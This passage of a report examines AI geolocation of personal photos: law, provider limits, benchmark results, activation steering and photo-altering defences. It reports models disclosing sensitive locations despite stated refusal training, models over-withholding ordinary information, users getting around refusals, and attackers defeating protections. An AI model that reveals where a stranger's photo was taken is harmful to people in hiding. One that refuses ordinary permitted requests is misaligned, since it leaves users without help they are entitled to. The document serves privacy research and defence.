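where D₀ is the amount of original training data and D₁ the amount added. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a fine-tuner adds a million street photos at 1,000 tokens each. That is 1 billion tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the original. The fine-tuner would need more than 3 billion photos to reach the threshold. Yet far less training than that could turn a mediocre geolocator into a good one, as ETHAN's results suggest. The threshold measures effort, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the new skill is.

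If the fine-tuner sells a finished product for a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of that system. Its customers can also become providers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use assumes the provider's obligations. A police force that downloads an open-weight model and uses it to profile suspects would therefore have to document and test the system itself, rather than rely on a developer that never intended that use.

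The legal gap for institutions is therefore smaller than Privacy International suggests. Data protection law already holds the organisation that decides to locate a photo responsible for doing so, however many companies helped build the model. The remaining problems are mainly weak enforcement, as Clearview's unpaid fines show, and a lack of evidence, because the person in the photo rarely learns that anyone has located it.

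The law leaves a gap when a private person uses an open-weight model. The user is probably exempt, the fine-tuner may have handled only pictures of roads, and the developer never sees the victim's photo. Product liability is unlikely to fill this gap. New EU rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they exclude free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They also require a defect, and a model that correctly locates a woman's flat has worked properly.

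## Limits that AI providers can build into their models

A company that runs a vision-language model handles every request before the user gets an answer, so it can limit what the model reveals. When someone uploads a stranger's photo and asks where it was taken, the company can have the model answer as precisely as possible, refuse all such requests, name only the country or city, or respond case by case depending on what the photo shows.

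### What a blanket refusal costs

Privacy International lists verifying news images, responding to disasters and helping blind people among the benefits of photo geolocation. A model that refused every location request would provide none of these. A reporter couldn't use it to check whether a photo of a burning fuel depot was taken in the town named in the caption. A rescue team couldn't use it to locate a family that had posted a photo from a flooded street without an address. A blind person couldn't use it to check from a photo whether the building in front of them is the right one.

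When TechCrunch asked OpenAI about the privacy risks of its o3 and o4-mini models, the company gave similar examples. Its reply, reproduced in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025), mentions accessibility, research and emergency response. Some of these benefits are smaller than they sound, since a blind person can already find the street with their phone's GPS, and the model mainly helps them find the right door.

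Naming only the city would preserve very little of these benefits, because reporters and rescue teams need the exact place, just as a stalker does. Reporters seldom need help identifying the depot's country, and the rescue team already knows which city has flooded. Less precise answers would suit geography lessons, which Grainge and colleagues list as another benefit.

### Control by level

The idea of limiting answers to a chosen level of detail comes from Mendes and colleagues, who built the GPTGeoChat dataset in 2024 to test it. The dataset pairs each photo with a conversation about it between an annotator and GPT-4V, and contains 4,072 replies from the model. After each reply, the annotator recorded how much the model had revealed so far, on five levels: country, city, neighbourhood, name of the exact place, and coordinates.

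In this design, an administrator or the photo's owner sets a limit, and a second model reads the conversation and flags any reply that goes past it. The system can then replace the reply with a polite refusal or rewrite it with less detail.

Suppose replies may reveal the country where a photo was taken, but nothing more specific. GPT-4V infers from English signs and dollar prices on a food truck's menu that the photo comes from the United States, and the moderator allows this reply. The user then asks about the menu, and GPT-4V mentions that the phone number's area code, 504, belongs to the New Orleans region. The moderator should flag this reply, even though the question was about the menu. A filter that only looks for place names would not be enough, because a reply can mention a place without revealing where the photo was taken.

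Ordinary models with a suitable prompt caught leaks of the country or city about as well as specially trained ones. For finer details, such as the name of a restaurant, moderators seemed to need extra training on labelled conversations.

But limiting a model to a given level of detail, such as the city, protects some people much more than others. Someone in Lisbon is still well hidden if the model names the city, while naming a village may narrow the search to only 200 people. If a woman has fled to another city, naming that city reveals what she needs to hide. A limit based on population would be fairer than one based on categories such as "city" or "village", though it wouldn't help her much either.

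It is also unclear who should set the limit on a public chatbot. Mendes and colleagues contrast a travel influencer, who may want people to find a place, with a private person who posts photos taken near home. Each could choose a sensible limit for their own photos. But a stranger may upload those photos to a chatbot, which can't ask the owner what limit to apply.

### Two photos of one street

Without the owner's instructions, a model could try to work out what the owner and the people in the photo would expect. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to think about this. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. Each flow is described by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it is sent.

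A rule that sets one level of location detail for every photo must either withhold useful information or expose sensitive information. For example, a baker might post a photo of her shop front to attract customers, while a passer-by posts one of a woman leaving the clinic next door. The coordinates are almost identical, but an exact location for the first photo helps customers find the bakery, while an exact location for the second may reveal something about the woman's health. She did not post the photo and may not know it exists.

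Who receives the location also matters. The woman's sister, who may want to pick her up, can upload the same photo with the same question as her former husband, who may want to confront her, and a model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

### How often models disclose too much

*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested whether models can make such judgments. To build the test, VLM-GEOPRIVACY, the researchers started with more than 100,000 photos from public collections, had a model pick out those with sensitive features, checked the selection by hand, and kept 1,200. In about 61% of these, the main sensitive feature was a person who was apparently in the picture incidentally.

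Annotators answered seven questions about each photo. These covered how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer meant to show the place or an activity, whether any faces were visible, whether the people were with the photographer, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked location clues. For the last question, annotators chose the right level of disclosure: no location, country or city, or the exact place.

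Yang and colleagues wrote the rules for answering, drawing partly on the GDPR and American law on children's privacy. Under these rules, a model should generally give no location for photos of homes, religious gatherings, politically sensitive events, unlawful acts or children, but can generally give an exact location for landmarks and scenery. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 200 photos, and their agreement on the right level of location detail was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

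That is good agreement, but it mostly shows that the two annotators applied the rules in the same way. Nobody asked the people in the photos about their intent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure intent as an outsider would perceive it, and they argue that this is the only kind available to a model.

They then tested 14 models. In the simplest version, they asked each model where the photo was taken, and another model classified the level of detail in the answer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, counted the labels for 1,198 of the photos: 485 for no location, 240 for country or city, and 473 for the exact place. These counts make it possible to calculate how three fixed rules would have scored beside the models:

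| Behaviour | Right level | Too much detail | Too little detail | Average error in levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always give the exact place | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Always give country or city | 20.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% | 0.80 |
| Always refuse | 40.5% | 0% | 59.5% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 0.72 |
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 0.67 |
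| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 43.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 0.65 |

The best of the 14 models, o3, chose the right level for about half the photos, only nine percentage points more than a program that refuses everything. Of the three fixed rules, always naming the country or city is right least often, but it has the smallest average error because it is never off by more than one level.

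Claude Sonnet 4 was right almost exactly as often as o3, but it usually erred by withholding too much, and o3 by revealing too much. Which of them is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If one answer with too much detail does as much harm as w answers with too little, the total cost per 100 photos is

cost = w · (too much) + (too little)

When a leak counts the same as an unhelpful answer (w = 1), Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 score almost equally, at 50.7 and 50.3, where lower is better. When a leak counts twice as much (w = 2), Claude Sonnet 4 scores 62.2 and o3 scores 89.2, but refusing everything scores 59.5. So anyone who thinks a leak is at least twice as bad as an unhelpful answer should prefer a blanket refusal to every model in the table, at least on these photos. However, Yang and colleagues chose these photos because they were sensitive. The photos people ordinarily ask chatbots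 about would include more landmarks and empty streets, and refusing everything would score much worse on them.

An exact address counts as "too much detail" even if it is wrong. GPT-5 placed only 28.7% of all the photos within 1 km, so some of its excessively detailed answers would have sent a user to the wrong street.

The results are worse for the most sensitive photos, those whose label called for no location. GPT-5 gave a location for 83.5% of them, compared with 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Yang and colleagues also looked at five OpenAI models in more detail. Models should be more cautious when a face is visible, but three of the five then gave too much detail far more often than too little. When no face was visible, all five gave too little detail more often than too much.

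Some of the failure seems to come from models not acting on their own correct judgments. GPT-5 was right for 64.7% of photos when it had the rules and chose one of the three levels from a list, but for 45.3% when it just answered the question. Showing it three labelled examples of similar photos before it answered reduced its rate of excessive detail by 24.9%. Users can also get around refusals, and most of the models revealed more when Yang and colleagues tried to do this.

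The labels in VLM-GEOPRIVACY are based on the context in the photo and leave out the receiver's purpose. In one example, a photo of a protest, the label counts naming the parliament building in Kyiv as disclosing too much. The protesters may well need protection, but a journalist checking whether the protest took place in Kyiv needs exactly this answer. A model that followed the labels perfectly would therefore refuse some of the news checks that Privacy International considers a benefit.

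### Steering a model from the inside

GPT-5's better score on the multiple-choice version suggests that models detect more about a photo's sensitivity than their answers reflect. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence in four small open-weight models. They applied a simple formula to each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a photo and a question, taken from before it began its answer. The formula identified the right level of disclosure more often than the model's answer matched it.

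Their method uses this in two stages. They first average the hidden states for each of the three labels. The averages lie roughly in order along a direction a, from "exact place" through "country or city" to "no location". For a new photo with hidden state h, they compute

u = (h − h̄) · a

where h̄ is the average over all the photos used to build the method. A high u means that the photo looks private. Two cut-off values divide the scale into the three levels.

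Then they push the model towards the chosen level while it writes its answer:

- No location: h′ = h + α₁v₁
- Country or city: h′ = h
- Exact place: h′ = h + α₂v₂

Here v₁ is the difference between the model's average hidden states when it withholds the location and when it names a country or city. v₂ is the corresponding difference for exact answers, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly to steer the model. The model needs no retraining.

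Chen and colleagues tested this on 243 photos that they had set aside. The last column covers only the photos for which the label called for no location:

| Model | Right level | Too much detail | Too little detail | Gave a location anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% → 54.1% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% | 54.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% → 58.5% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% | 82.7% → 54.2% |
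| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7% → 54.3% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% | 83.7% → 53.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0% → 54.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% | 61.7% → 33.7% |

Steering made both kinds of mistake rarer on three of the four models. A prompt with a fixed privacy policy did not reduce both on any of the four. Even with steering, two of the models gave a location for more than half of the photos where they should have given none.

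Better judgment about photos would not be enough to fix this. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct level, the models still answered at the wrong level for 26% to 35% of photos, so pushing the hidden states often fails to change the answer. Stating the chosen level in words worked better than pushing the hidden states for Qwen3.5-4B (65.4% right versus 58.5%), but worse for the other three models.

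Steering reduced the models' general ability only slightly. On three standard tests of questions about images, it lowered scores by less than 3 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons and by 4.29 points in the other. Retraining a model on good answers gave better location behaviour than steering on two of the four models, but it could reduce general ability far more. On one of the tests, InstructBLIP scored 43.85% after retraining and 74.95% with steering.

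Chen and colleagues also report that the method generalises to the Californian photos of people and homes that Luo and colleagues took. After Chen and colleagues recomputed the directions from some of those photos, all four models chose the right level more often, with accuracy rising to between 29.7% and 44.0%. But 65 of the 101 test photos called for no location, so a model that always refused would have scored 64%, higher than any of the four.

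### What companies state and what their models do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. Police and intelligence agencies need the company's approval. The policies don't mention working out where a photo was taken. A man who used ChatGPT to find his former partner's new flat would clearly be breaking them, but someone who used it out of curiosity about a stranger's holiday picture probably wouldn't be.

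In its 2025 reply to TechCrunch, OpenAI also stated that it had trained o3 and o4-mini to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and that it monitored its services for abuse. When Yang and colleagues tested the two models, o3 gave a location for 72.0% of the photos that called for none, and o4-mini for 85.0%. These figures don't prove that the training failed, because OpenAI may define private information more narrowly than Yang and colleagues do. Oddly, o4-mini was also the model that so often refused in the study by Grainge and colleagues. The two studies used different photos and worded their requests differently, and either could explain the conflicting results. Users can't predict from OpenAI's statement what the model will do with a given picture.

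Anthropic has been more specific about location. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes an earlier version of the company's policy, which banned using its models to "target or track a person's physical location" without consent. Law enforcement agencies had reportedly complained that the policy hindered their work. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic writes that it continues to restrict surveillance, tracking and profiling. However, asking once where a photo was taken is not obviously tracking, and a model that sees only one photo can't detect whether the user has already submitted others of the same person.

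According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' terms, Anthropic's policy is now dated 12 November 2026. A privacy clause that the site captured in March prohibits violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". The rule is therefore only as broad as the law, which may exempt a private person using a chatbot.

Companies can also enforce their rules with classifiers, separate programs that inspect requests and block the forbidden ones. *GeoSAFE* (2025) describes one for questions about places. It performed well on written prompts, letting through 4.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocking 0.4% of the safe ones. A classifier for photo geolocation has to examine the photo as well, because a user can ask "where is this?" about a picture of a bakery or a women's refuge.

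In September 2026, Anthropic announced new classifiers along with its test of 6,000 Flickr photos, but it isn't clear whether the classifiers cover requests to locate people. The announcement's opening summary mentions misuse for surveillance and weapons development, and then classifiers that block "such misuse". The conclusion more precisely describes classifiers that detect and block requests related to weapons development. The narrower description is safer to rely on. Anthropic expects the classifiers to be imperfect, because the engineering skills used in weapons development also have harmless uses.

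The useful evidence about Google and xAI is how their models behave. Yang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a location for 86.0% of the photos for which it should have given none, the highest share among the nine models for which they report this figure. They didn't include xAI's Grok. Bellingcat's October 2026 test did, and no model in it seems to have refused for privacy reasons. But that test measured accuracy and doesn't show how Grok would treat a photo of somebody's home.

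VLM-GEOPRIVACY covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may be more or less careful. A company could check its own models by running the test before each release. Publishing the share of sensitive photos the models locate would give people more information than a policy does.

### Models that run without a provider

None of these limits apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans are part of the provider's service and don't come with the download, and neither does steering. Chen and colleagues tested steering on open-weight models, but they assume that a provider runs the model and that users can't access its hidden states. A user with a private copy can access them and can leave the steering out.

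Refusals that a developer trains into a model are included when it is downloaded, but anyone with a copy can alter the model. The developer can't detect the change, recall the copy or replace it with a safer version. The refusals may also be weak to begin with. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gave a location for 67.5% of the photos for which it should have given none.

This matters because the open-weight model Kimi K3 locates photos to within 1 km almost as often as Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic calls research into safer open-weight models urgent, though it also has a commercial reason to point out the risks of open models, since it sells closed ones.

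Limits on chatbots are still worth having. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some skill, and many people who would idly ask ChatGPT about a stranger's photo won't go to that trouble, though a man who has spent months looking for his former wife might.

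## Altering a photo before it is shared

Privacy International's report suggests adding "noise" to pictures. The couple in Lisbon could do this before posting, so they wouldn't have to rely on a chatbot refusing to locate the photo or on a law that may not cover the person looking for them. They could also change the details that reveal the location, such as the half-legible name on the café's awning. Researchers have built systems that add noise and systems that change revealing details.

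### Calculated noise

A digital photo is a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and people barely notice if every value shifts by a few steps. A vision-language model computes its answer from these numbers, so a program can search for small shifts that together change the answer a great deal. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, write the aim as a formula:

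maximise d( f(I + δ), G ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here I is the photo, δ is the list of shifts, f(I + δ) is the model's guess for the altered photo, G is the true location, and d is the distance between the guess and the true location. No shift can be larger than ε, so if ε is 8 steps, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. Suppose a model's score for the right city depends equally on n colour values, and increasing any of them by one step changes the score by w, up for some values and down for others. Calculated noise shifts every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by n · ε · w. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and change the score by about √n · ε · w. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so calculated noise would have about 388 times the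 effect.

Real models don't fit this explanation exactly, but tests support the distinction. In Liu and colleagues' test on Street View pictures, GPT-4.1 placed 9.1% of the unaltered pictures within 1 km and 9.6% of those with random noise. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026; one of two unrelated papers with that title) tested random noise so strong that people judged only 30.6% of the pictures natural. GPT-5 still named the right city for 30.6% of the photos, compared with 32.2% without the noise. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell more, from 21.1% to 11.9%. Even so, a grainy filter from a photo app would mostly spoil the picture and do little to hide its location.

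### Misleading a model from the outside

Calculating the noise requires information about how each pixel affects the model's answer, which the makers of closed models don't reveal. Researchers therefore calculate the noise on open models, usually versions of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They hope the noise transfers, meaning that it also misleads closed models such as Gemini or GPT.

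GeoShield aims its noise at the geographic part of a picture. A chatbot first describes the photo without mentioning anything that reveals the place. GeoShield converts both the photo and the description into vectors, and treats the difference as the geographic part:

z ≈ e(photo) − e(description)

The noise pushes the picture away from z while keeping it close to the description. GeoShield also detects revealing objects, such as a television tower. It calculates noise for small patches as well as the whole picture, because noise designed for a small image loses much of its effect when stretched over a large one.

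*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes ReasonBreak, a program based on the idea that a model narrows down a location in steps, so an early mistake should spoil the later ones. ReasonBreak divides a photo into as many as 64 blocks and lists the concepts visible in each, such as "Gothic architecture". It then adds noise intended to make each block look unlike any of its concepts.

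They designed the noise using versions of CLIP and tested it on seven other models. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not a fully independent test, because it had also listed the concepts in the test photos, which helped determine the noise. For each model, they measured the share of correct guesses that ReasonBreak removed:

protection = (correct before − correct after) / correct before

On average, ReasonBreak prevented 33.8% of correct guesses for census tracts, which are roughly neighbourhoods, and 33.5% for the smaller census blocks. The best earlier method prevented 19.4% and 16.8%. ReasonBreak is clearly better, but about two thirds of the correct guesses were still correct after the photos were altered. The block results also seem to be based on very few photos, since the three methods' scores for o3 (25.9%, 18.5% and 14.8%) match 7, 5 and 4 photos out of 27.

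All seven models still located two of the photos, both of which had large, readable text naming the place. This is a basic weakness of faint noise, because models can usually read a sign that people can still read.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that makes its changes at a different point, inside a diffusion model, an image generator that produces pictures by removing noise in steps. The method turns the photo partly into noise and then rebuilds it. At each step, it adjusts the generator's compressed internal version of the picture so that GeoCLIP matches the result to a false location. Other terms in the calculation keep edges and surfaces close to the original. GeoCLIP was trained to match pictures with coordinates, so Wang and colleagues expect it to be a better stand-in for a geolocating chatbot than CLIP.

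They compared the methods on the photos of identifiable people at home that Luo and colleagues had taken in California:

| Model | Unaltered, within 1 km | GeoShield | ReasonBreak | Diffusion method | Within 25 km, unaltered → diffusion method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
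| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 7.1% | 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 50.6% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 29.8% → 18.2% |

GeoShield hardly affected how well Claude Opus 4.5 located photos. The diffusion method was most effective at preventing guesses within 1 km on every model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed nearly half of the photos within 25 km of their true location. The method can hide a street from someone who already knows the city, but a person who has fled to another city needs to hide the city too.

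Wang and colleagues left out photos of people away from home, reasoning that models can hardly locate them. This is odd, because Luo and colleagues found that models did best on such photos.

### Changing the clues instead

Adding noise to a photo leaves clues such as the tram and the awning visible. Removing the most revealing detail works poorly. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model guessed that a photo of a row of luxury shops was taken in Columbus, Ohio. It gave the same answer after they removed the Tiffany shop front, because the rest of the scene still pointed there. When they instead added a plaque naming José Martí, the model changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida.

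Their figures for o3 on 172 photos show the same pattern. It named the right city for 28.6% of the originals, 25.4% after a white patch covered the top clue, and 24.0% after blurring. When Xu and colleagues' system could also replace the clue or add a false one, the figure fell to 9.4%. The model can still use the remaining clues when one is hidden, but a false clue points it to a different place.

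GeoShift, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, uses false clues systematically. It first lists what should stay the same, such as the climate, terrain, plants and density of buildings, and chooses a false location where these would look normal. It next lists the small details that could be changed and plans edits to a few. An image editor then changes only those areas. GeoShift can also add a faint watermark naming the false location.

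It chose Sydney to replace San Diego in a photo of the waterfront. The edits changed a ship's name from *Surprise* to *Endeavour*, replaced "Berkeley" with "Sydney", changed a sign about a tall ship of California to mention Australia, and swapped the American flag for an Australian one. The harbour, the sky and the ships themselves did not change.

On the 525 photos that Shi and colleagues had used to test GeoTrace, the edits reduced the share that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km of the true location from 25.71% to 3.81% (20 photos), and raised its median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. GPT-5-mini's share within 1 km fell from 16.95% to 2.48% (13 photos). Edits made without planning worked less well against GPT-5-mini, which still placed 9.52% within 1 km when Shi and colleagues just asked an image editor to make each picture look like the false location. Those edits also changed the pictures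 far more.

GeoShift made about three edits per photo. Compressing the protected photos or resizing them and then restoring their original size, as social media sites often do, didn't weaken the protection against locating them to within 1 km.

### Two systems named GeoCloak

*GeoCloak: An Agentic Framework for Semantics-Preserving Geolocation Privacy via Peripheral Clue Manipulation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that edits a photo until its own model can no longer name the right country, or until it has tried 20 times. One part of the system lists the clues in the photo and guesses the location, and another part changes those clues. The system reverses any edit that alters the main objects or makes the picture too different from the original.

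In a photo from Rabat, for example, the system gave a car a French number plate, and the guess moved only to Casablanca. It failed twice to change a shop sign acceptably, so it replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one. The guess then moved to Oran, in Algeria. The system can also add calculated noise, but the edits have a larger effect. On one set of photos, attackers originally named the right city 24.1% of the time. Edits alone cut this to 5.1%, noise alone to 15.4%, and both together to 4.0%.

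Xu and colleagues' November system, described in a paper subtitled *Defending Against Geolocation Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models via Perceptual Image Editing*, is simpler. It picks one small, informative clue and makes three versions of the photo, one with the clue removed, one with it replaced and one with another clue added. It keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest. Unlike GeoShift and the October GeoCloak, it doesn't need the photo's true location.

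The next table applies ReasonBreak's protection formula to each system's average accuracy across the models in its main test. "Close" means within 1 km or on the right street, and "city" means within 25 km or in the right city.

| System | Close guesses removed | City guesses removed | General models tested | How the pictures looked | Time and cost per photo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
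| GeoShift, Shi and colleagues | 85% | 80% | 2 | Automatic measures only | 36 seconds, 6 cents |
| GeoCloak, Wu and colleagues | – | 76% | 5 | 4.43 out of 5 | 8.3 minutes, 32 cents (medians) |
| GeoCloak, Xu and colleagues | 81% | 76% | 8 | 85% judged natural | 75 seconds of editing, 5 or 6 model queries |
| Diffusion method, Wang and colleagues | 85% | 35% | 5 | Above 4.85 out of 5 | 122 seconds on a gaming graphics card |

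The tests used different photos, so small differences in the results mean little, but the three systems that change clues removed more than twice as many correct city guesses as the diffusion method. The diffusion method leaves signs and objects almost unchanged, and its three expert raters found the pictures very natural. For comparison, people judged 98% of Xu and colleagues' unaltered photos natural. Someone who only wants to hide a street may prefer the diffusion method, but someone who needs to hide the city has to accept a partly false picture.

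Wu and colleagues ran the broadest test. They used photos from 108 countries and excluded those dominated by famous landmarks, since people who post such photos presumably don't mind revealing where they are. They also tested other kinds of attackers, including the commercial geolocation service GeoSeer, which named the right city for 30.7% of one set of photos before protection and 5.7% after. In the same study, GeoShield cut the average city accuracy of the general models and a specialised agent from 41.2% to 19.7%, but two raters gave its pictures only 2.53 out of 5.

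### Attackers who expect edits

A stalker who suspects that a photo contains false clues can tell the model to look for them. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks on GeoShift. They told the model to match the overall scene instead of reasoning from details, to discard clues that conflicted with the rest, or to give three possible locations. Asking for three locations worked best. One of Gemini-3-Flash's three answers was within 1 km of the true location for 9.02% of the protected photos, compared with 3.81% when it gave a single answer.

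The 9% figure is the better estimate of the risk from a determined person, because a stalker can check three places on Street View in an evening. Shi and colleagues call allowing three answers a weaker test of success, which is fair for comparing models.

In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the model detected that the clues were inconsistent and rejected the false ones. In the other 35%, something in the scene was too distinctive to disguise with small edits. If these shares refer to the 20 photos that Gemini-3-Flash still located within 1 km, the first kind of failure accounts for 13 of them.

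Wu and colleagues told five models that a photo might contain false clues. On protected photos, this warning raised the share of cities the models identified correctly from 11.1% to 15.9%. On unprotected photos, it lowered the share from 43.4% to 41.6%. Wu and colleagues argue that attackers therefore can't use the warning without knowing whether a photo is protected. But the loss on unprotected photos is small, at less than two percentage points, and an attacker could query a model both with and without the warning.

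Calculated noise has a different weakness, because an attacker can try to remove it. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaning program on some of their most vulnerable photos. Claude Opus 4.5 placed none of the protected photos within 1 km of their true location before cleaning and 13.3% afterwards. It placed 20% of the cleaned unprotected photos within 1 km, so cleaning removed most of the protection against this model. Wang and colleagues report using 150 photos, but nearly all their percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests there may have been only 30. In that case, the difference between 13.3% and 20% is two photos. Cleaning also has a drawback for the attacker, because Wu and colleagues found that the same program blurred text and people.

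### Where altering a photo falls short

None of these systems can protect a photo that is already online. The owner can replace it with an altered copy, but anyone who saved the original still has it, and comparing the two would show which details the owner wanted to hide.

A photo's protection can also weaken after it is posted, because the photo stays the same while models improve. Shi and colleagues expect noise designed around particular models to become outdated quickly, and GeoShield's weak result against Claude Opus 4.5 is consistent with this. Edits may last longer because they change what the picture shows. Wu and colleagues' system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan its edits, yet it reduced the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at identifying the city from 51.3% to 13.8%. None of the four main tests included Claude Fable or Gemini 4 Argon, which were among the leaders in Bellingcat's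 October 2026 test.

Small risks also add up across an account. If Gemini-3-Flash has an independent 3.81% chance of placing each protected photo within 1 km, its chance of at least one hit in ten photos is

1 − (1 − 0.0381)¹⁰ ≈ 32%

Without protection, the same calculation gives 95%. Ten photos of one home may be easier to locate than ten unrelated ones, because an attacker can compare them. If GeoShift moved the balcony to Naples in one picture and to Marseille in the next, the contradiction would reveal the edits. Shi and colleagues suggest moving all photos of a place to the same false location, but haven't tested this.

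Wang and colleagues also tested sets of three photos. Combining the photos made the models more accurate, and they placed up to 33.3% of the unprotected sets within 1 km of the true location. The diffusion method still increased the errors, but the errors were smaller than for single protected photos. It isn't clear how close together the photos were, because the paper gives a radius of 25 metres in one place and 25 km in another.

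Using an online service to protect a photo also means giving it the original. The strongest form of GeoShift sends the photo to Google's models, as does Wu and colleagues' main version, which also needs the true location. This could worry a dissident who fears that a government will demand the company's records, though it may not worry a woman hiding from a former partner. Wu and colleagues also offer a version that runs open-weight models on the user's own computer. On the set of photos where their main version reduced city accuracy from 24.1% to 4.0%, the open-weight version reduced it to 7.4%. The diffusion method needs only 2.7 GB of graphics memory, which many home computers have, but Wang and colleagues plan to share the code only with academic researchers who ask for it.

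False details can also cause problems. Suppose a woman photographs a front door that her former partner has kicked in, changes the house number and posts the picture. If she later needs it in court, his lawyer can truthfully say that she altered it. Someone who edits a photo should therefore keep the untouched file, with its metadata, somewhere private. A false street sign in a picture of a protest or air strike could also lead journalists to dismiss a genuine picture or report the event in the wrong town. In the San Diego example, GeoShift's watermark included a date as well as a false place.

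A false address may also belong to someone. A real street sign and house number from another city could lead a stalker to people who have nothing to do with the photo, while an invented shop name is fairly harmless.

### Cropping, waiting and a smaller audience

Simpler measures, such as cropping, don't falsify anything. The closest evidence on cropping comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that covering a single clue lowered o3's city accuracy by only about three percentage points. Cropping out one shop sign probably won't help much more than that. Cropping to a face and a plain wall should work much better, because it removes nearly everything a model could use, including clues the owner hasn't noticed. But the couple would lose the tram and the street, which may be why they took the picture.

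Travelers can easily wait until after a trip to share their photos, which also keeps a burglar from learning that their home is empty. Waiting does not help with pictures taken at home.

Limiting who can see a photo works against every model, present or future, as long as nobody in the audience passes the photo on. It is also one of the few measures that help with old photos, since many sites let users hide past posts. Someone with years of pictures online will probably benefit more from spending an hour hiding or deleting them than from protecting the next one with GeoShift.

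People can also ask a chatbot where a photo was taken before they post it. If it answers correctly, they have a good reason to crop the photo or keep it private. A wrong answer or a refusal is only weak reassurance, because another model may do better. The check also sends the photo to a company.

It is sensible for someone in hiding to first limit who can see their account, then hide old photos, and then post new ones only with plain backgrounds. If a photo has to be public, such as one for a small business, altering the location clues in it is a reasonable extra precaution. Friends who post photos of the person in hiding need to take the same care.
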